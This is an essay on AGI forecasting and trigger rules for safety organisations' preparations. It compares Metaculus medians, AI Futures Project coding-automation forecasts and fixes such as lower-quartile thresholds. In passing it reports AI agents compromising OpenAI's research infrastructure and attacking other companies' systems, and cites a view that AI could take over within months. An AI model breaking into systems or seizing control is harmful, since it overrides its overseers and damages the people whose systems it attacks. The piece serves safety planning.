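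People may also change their minds without a general milestone. In the scenario, an employee leaks a memo about the AI's warning signs to the New York Times, which adds to the pressure to slow down. In reality, the attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Dario Amodei that AI should slow down. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* would call an event like this a "warning shot". Such an event could happen well before any AGI definition is met, or not at all.

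The political reply is strongest if planners split the response into parts. Suppose 12 of the 18 months go on work that needs no one's permission, such as drafting a law and developing ways to check that other countries have stopped training new models. The other six go on getting the law passed and enforced. An organisation that finishes the first part before the milestone needs only six months after it. That fits within the 8.45-month gap at the short end of the Metaculus range, but if recognising the milestone took three months, the organisation would finish about two weeks late.

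OpenAI's handling of Astra is a small example of early preparation. The company published its Preparedness Framework 32 months before it had to decide whether to restrict the model. A company can restrict its own model far more easily than a government can pass a law, but preparing early leaves both with less to do later.

### A late trigger as a backstop

General milestones can still be useful as a fallback. An organisation might decide to act when AI first breaks into a hardened test network, and no later than the day the strong question resolves. The second condition takes almost no effort to add, and it helps in cases where nobody runs the narrower test, a company hides the result, or the staff can't agree on what it means.

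A backstop is most useful for dangers that depend on broad ability, such as mass unemployment. On the Metaculus figures, an 18-month response that begins promptly at weak AGI also has roughly a 60% chance of being ready before superintelligence, which is poor for a main plan but much better than having no plan.

The risk is that people treat the backstop as a reason to wait. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which astronomers learn that aliens will land in thirty years. Nobody would put off thinking about the landing, and anyone who proposed doing nothing yet should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when. Similarly, if a safety organisation with a late trigger can't name the work that has to start earlier, it probably hasn't looked for any.

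Even as a backstop, the weak AGI milestone comes too late for the slowest responses. If the median forecast is right, a student who starts a doctorate on the day weak AGI arrives will finish at least 20 months after superintelligence does. Anyone who wants more trained researchers by the time superintelligence arrives has to start recruiting them before the milestone.

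## Acting on forecast dates instead of the event

An organisation that has to start changing its strategy before weak AGI arrives could use a forecast-based trigger. It would act when the forecast date of a milestone is less than a set time away, such as 18 months, without waiting for somebody to run the tests or for a panel to vote. If the forecast is good, this can give it lead time that it would lose by waiting for the event.

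Metaculus reports a median, the date by which forecasters give the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. If an organisation needs 18 months to respond and starts when the median is 18 months away, it has only an even chance of being ready in time.

### The weak question, always two years away

In early 2020 the median for the weak question was around 2051. By July 2023 it had come forward about 25 years, to January 2026, according to The Decoder. That month passed with the question still open, and by then forecasters had moved the date back several times. Dated copies of Anthony's question show how:

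| Date of snapshot | Median forecast | Months away |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 22 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 |
| February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | 24 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 |

A search listing dates the last snapshot to July 2026, but the text from Metaculus dates from 26 October. Such listings can be more than a year out of date. One gives August 2025 for a copy of the strong question, although that copy links to an article from November 2026. If July were right, the median would have been about 14 months away instead of 10, which is still within 18 months.

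Between January 2025 and June 2026, almost 17 months passed and the median forecast for weak AGI moved 18 months later. Anyone who checked every few months would have found the forecast date about two years away each time. The median then moved almost ten months earlier in about four months.

A rule to act when the median is within 18 months would not have applied on any of the first six dates, though it came close in 2025. If the median on Anthony's question had stayed where it was on 31 August, the organisation would have acted on 19 October, but by 30 October forecasters had pushed it back by six months.

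By 26 October 2026 the median date was well within the limit. An organisation that noticed only then and started an 18-month response would finish in late April 2028, almost eight months after the median date. Weekly checks would have helped, but the limit was too short. It has to be longer than the response takes, because the median can move suddenly. With a 24-month limit, the organisation would have acted by January 2025 and been ready in late July 2026, about when OpenAI was dealing with agents that had compromised its research infrastructure.

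### The strong question and the coding milestones

Between February 2025 and December 2026, the strong question's median moved more than three years later and then returned to within eleven days of its starting date. It was 4 April 2030 in Metaculus' copy of February 2025 and June 2033 that October. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* records a median of April 2033 from February 2026, and Metaculus showed February 2033 that June. The median was November 2030 by late October 2026 and 15 April 2030 in early December. Even then it was 40 months away, so an 18-month rule would not have applied at any of these points.

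The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved faster. These are their medians for the automated coder (AC), followed by their November forecast for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR):

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (AC) | late 2029 | early 2032 | no forecast |
| April 2026 (AC) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | no forecast |
| August 2026 (AC) | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
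| November 2026 (SAR) | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

A SAR can do everything an AC can, so the last row implies AC in 2027 or earlier. The 18-month rule would have applied by August on Kokotajlo's forecast, which then put AC 15 months away, but only in November on Lifland's and Halstead's. An 18-month response starting in November would end in May 2028, after the end of the year in which Lifland and Halstead expected SAR.

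Their earlier forecasts had moved in both directions too. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median for AGI from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. It stayed there for two years, then moved out to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then out to 2035 by January 2026.

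### Why the dates moved

Some of the changes in forecast dates came from new evidence. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier after the length of coding tasks AI could complete kept growing quickly with new models. In November the biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Other shifts in forecast dates came from changes to the forecasters' own model. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. In its breakdown of a five-year shift, slower progress than expected on coding tasks accounted for only about seven months. Most of the rest came from new assumptions, above all that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding. Correcting a bad model is a good reason to change a forecast, but a safety organisation that relaxed that winter would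 have been responding mainly to the model's revision. The new model soon had problems too. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

A forecast date can also move later in a year of fast progress if people had expected even faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reported that the length of task AI could complete had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. But he had seen reasonable arguments for a much bigger jump, which had not happened. This may partly explain why the Metaculus dates slipped in autumn 2025.

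The slip looks like a mistake in hindsight. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months took six to 18. If forecasters keep underestimating progress, a trigger based on their dates will come late.

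The weak question's forecasters can be partly defended because they were also predicting when somebody would arrange a Turing test and an Atari game, and how strictly a panel would read the rules. That date could slip even while AI improved quickly. Outsiders can't tell whether a median moved because forecasters changed their minds about AI or about how the tests would be arranged and judged.

Finally, forecasters can change their assumptions about what others will do. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues began to assume no slowdown. Their earlier published notes implied that they allowed for one, though some of them did not. Part of the change in their forecasts between April and August could therefore reflect the new assumption.

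A forecast that assumes no slowdown is a better warning than one that allows for a pause, because it shows how long an organisation has if nobody acts. If a pause looks likely, a forecast that allows for it will move later, and an organisation that relies on that forecast may put off its own work, including its campaign for the pause. The Metaculus questions do not assume that there will be no slowdown, and their users list government regulation among the factors that could change the date.

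### Three repairs

An organisation can avoid reorganising because of a brief dip in the median by requiring it to stay within the limit for a set period, such as three months. With a 20-month limit, the median would have qualified on 31 August 2025 and stopped qualifying by the end of October, so a three-month requirement would have prevented any action.

But acting in August 2025 would have been right, because an 18-month response started then would be ready at the end of February 2027, six months before the median date forecasters gave in October 2026. The requirement also adds three months of delay when the danger really is getting closer. It makes sense for a step that is hard to reverse, such as closing a research programme, but very little sense for drafting a plan.

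Another fix is to wait until several forecasts agree, but they rarely forecast the same thing. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasting groups, notes that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The expert panel LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a human, and its median forecast is 2050. An organisation that required every group to agree would wait until about the end of 2048 if LEAP's date held.

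Requiring two forecasts out of three is more practical. If the three were the weak question and Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AC forecasts, an 18-month rule would have applied by 26 October 2026. But agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same reports and each other's work. Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the key factors for the strong question. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several people who changed their forecasts in response to METR's report, including Paul Christiano, who now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If METR overestimated AI's role in the acceleration, they could all be wrong for the same reason. Tadepalli suspects that additional computing power for experiments drove much of it.

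The third repair replaces the median with a lower probability. An organisation might act once the milestone has a 25% chance of arriving within 18 months. Metaculus publishes the date needed for this, the lower quartile, and the rule gives very different results from one based on the median:

| Rule | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Median within 18 months | between 20 June and 26 October 2026 | not by early December 2026 |
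| Same, for three months in a row | between 20 September 2026 and 26 January 2027, if the median stays within the limit | not by early December 2026 |
| 25% chance within 18 months | by 28 January 2025 | by 26 October 2026 |

A median doesn't show how likely an early arrival is. In October 2026, the strong question's median was four years away, but its lower quartile was March 2028, 17 months away. In August, Lifland put the median for AC at January 2030 but gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027.

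This is the best of the three fixes, because an organisation can require a higher probability for a more burdensome response. A response with little burden may be worth starting at a 5% chance, while a public call for a pause might need 40%. The drawback is more false alarms. If the forecasters are well calibrated, an organisation that acts at a 25% threshold should expect the milestone not to arrive within the 18 months about three times out of four.

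They may not be, particularly about unlikely outcomes, as the AI Futures Project's 4% shows. The weak question's lower quartile also became hard to interpret, because in the October snapshot it was 23 September 2026, more than a month in the past. Some users may not have updated old forecasts. Others may have believed that a system announced by then, such as GPT-6 Astra, would turn out to qualify. The question resolves to the date of the announcement, so if they were right, the milestone had already passed without being recognized.

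### A useful forecast from a poor definition

Small differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but to be able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Those two milestones sound almost the same but were forecast 69 years apart, so a planner shouldn't rely much on the date itself.

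Changes in the date are more informative, as long as the question's wording stays the same. Between June and October 2026, the weak question's median moved almost ten months earlier and the strong question's moved 27 months earlier. The weak question depends on an old video game and the strong one on a model car, so both medians most likely moved because forecasters had become more impressed with AI in general. A planner could have learned this from either question, even though the criteria are odd.

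The same two questions were misleading in 2025. Both median forecasts moved to later dates that year, so a planner who followed them would have felt less urgency in the months before AI agents began attacking other companies' systems. Neither forecast should therefore be enough to justify cancelling preparations that other evidence supports.

A forecast of a better milestone would help more, and safety organisations no longer have to rely on public websites for one. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A safety organisation could now write its own question, such as when a freely available model will first break into a hardened company network, and get a new AI forecast every week.

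It is less clear how well AI forecasters handle unusual questions, and Alexander counts conditional forecasts, which assume that something else happens first, among the unsolved problems. The question "When will AI replace human researchers if nobody slows down?" is both unusual and conditional. An organisation could start with forecasts of milestones a few months away and give longer-range forecasts more weight if the short-range ones prove accurate.

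Until then, it needs plans that still work if the forecast date is wrong. Mowshowitz thinks SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He rejects any plan that needs more time than SAR in 2027 would allow, and any plan that fails if AI takes longer. An organisation with 18 months of work to do in November 2026 could meet the first demand only by doing the most urgent part within weeks. It could meet the second by keeping enough money and staff to continue into 2029.
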